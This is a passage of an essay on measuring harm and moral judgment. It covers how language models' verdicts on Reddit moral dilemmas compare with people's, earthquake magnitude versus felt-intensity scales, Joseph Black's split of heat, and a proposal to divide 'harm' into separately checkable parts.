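A large collection of divided verdicts comes from a Reddit forum where people describe something they have done and ask whether they were in the wrong. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) turned posts from late 2024 into the Moral Dilemma Dataset, which has 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 judgments. In one dilemma, a man wouldn't pay for his brother's graduate school although he could afford it. They asked language models, now several generations old, for as many judgments of each dilemma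 as people had given, and compared how often people and models judged the behaviour acceptable.

The models' verdicts were close to people's where people agreed. Where people split almost evenly, the share giving each verdict differed from people's by about 34 percentage points for the GPT models and 30 for a mixed panel of models. With about 32 judgments per dilemma, two samples from the same evenly divided crowd would differ by about 10 points by chance, so chance explains only part of the gap. The models often settled on one answer. Their ten most common values also made up 81.6% of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for people's ten most common. When the researchers told the models which values people tend to cite on each topic, the average gap fell from 22 points to 8.

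Russo and colleagues count a model as better when it reproduces the split. This makes sense if, as the researchers assume, such dilemmas rarely have a single right answer, but the data can't show that. A crowd would also split evenly if half of it were mistaken, or if the post left out something important and readers made different assumptions about it.

The reasons people give are more revealing than the split. In an example that Russo and colleagues use to introduce the dataset, one commenter says the asker owes more to his two children, and another says family comes first. Their dispute is about what the asker owes to whom, so even a perfect measure of what the brother and the children stand to lose wouldn't end it.

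### Two sizes for one earthquake

If a measure depends on choices that the evidence doesn't settle, its makers could ask the people it affects to help make those choices. Anna Alexandrova and Mark Fabian had the staff and beneficiaries of a British charity help define well-being and choose the questions for measuring it. Andrew Schroeder would rather use the values of the democratic public as a whole, because he fears people will stop trusting science if each group gets its own version.

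Ohnesorge (2024), in *We Should Not Align Quantitative Measures with Stakeholder Values*, objects that both proposals assume a measure built around any group's values could still be a sound quantity. His counterexample is the size of earthquakes. The nineteenth-century Rossi-Forel scale ranked the shaking at each place in ten levels, using signs such as "general panic". It gave residents the information they wanted, but nothing suggested that its steps were equal, and the signs didn't always increase together. In 1935 Charles Richter introduced magnitude, which gives each earthquake one number based on the waves it sends out. A later version depends on the area, slip and stiffness of the fault. Seismologists now had a proper quantity, but only because they had changed what "size" meant, and it was of little use for predicting damage in a particular street.

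A magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck New Zealand in September 2010 and killed nobody directly. In February 2011, a magnitude 6.2 earthquake released about a twentieth of the energy, but it struck beneath Christchurch and killed 185 people. Its lower magnitude is no reason to tell the survivors they are wrong to think it was the worse of the two.

One example isn't enough to support Ohnesorge's conclusion that sound measurement and people's values "frequently" conflict. Seismologists also went back to collecting residents' reports of shaking, so they now use both scales. Still, the example should worry a developer who precisely measures one aspect of harm and calls it "harm". Consultation carries the opposite risk. An inspector in 1850 who let schoolmasters define harm to pupils would have built the schoolmasters' mistake into the measure.

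### Harm may be several things

"Heat" also turned out to mean two things, how hot something is and how much heat it holds. The Scottish chemist Joseph Black distinguished them in about 1760. A cup of boiling water is hotter than a warm bath, but when both cool to room temperature, the bath gives off nearly 200 times as much heat. Before this distinction, two people could disagree about which had "more heat" and both be right.

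"Harm" may need dividing in the same way. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg separated harm as a setback to someone's interests from harm as a wrong done to that person. The table divides it further, using caning as the example.

| Question about caning | What could show that most people have it wrong |
|---|---|
| Does it injure pupils or make them ill? | Medical evidence from pupils who were caned and similar pupils who weren't |
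| How bad does it feel? | The pupils' own reports, if they can speak without fear of the master |
| Does it set back something that matters in a pupil's life? | Evidence about what happens to him later, together with a view about what matters |
| Does he deserve it? | Argument, but no measurement |

Injury is like temperature, and a classifier that predicted injuries well could correct nearly everybody. How a pupil feels when caned is more like comfort. Adults who say caning hardly hurts can be wrong, because the pupils know better how it feels, but a classifier that contradicted the pupils would almost certainly be wrong. Later setbacks fall somewhere between the two.

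A naturalist like Boyd could object that these parts form a single cluster. That is a good reason to keep the general word for ordinary use, but it helps less with disputed cases, such as the secret films or the news of a cancer, where some of the parts are present without the others.

Splitting the harm score into parts makes it checkable only if each part has its own source of evidence. Perspective offered separate scores for insults, threats and other kinds of abuse, but it learned all of them from raters' verdicts. Somebody must also weigh the parts against one another to decide whether a site should remove a message. But if one message makes its readers more ill, more frightened and more isolated than another does, and its readers have done no more to deserve it, then it is more harmful on any weighting. People who had ranked the two messages the other way because they misjudged those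 effects would then have a reason to change their overall verdict.
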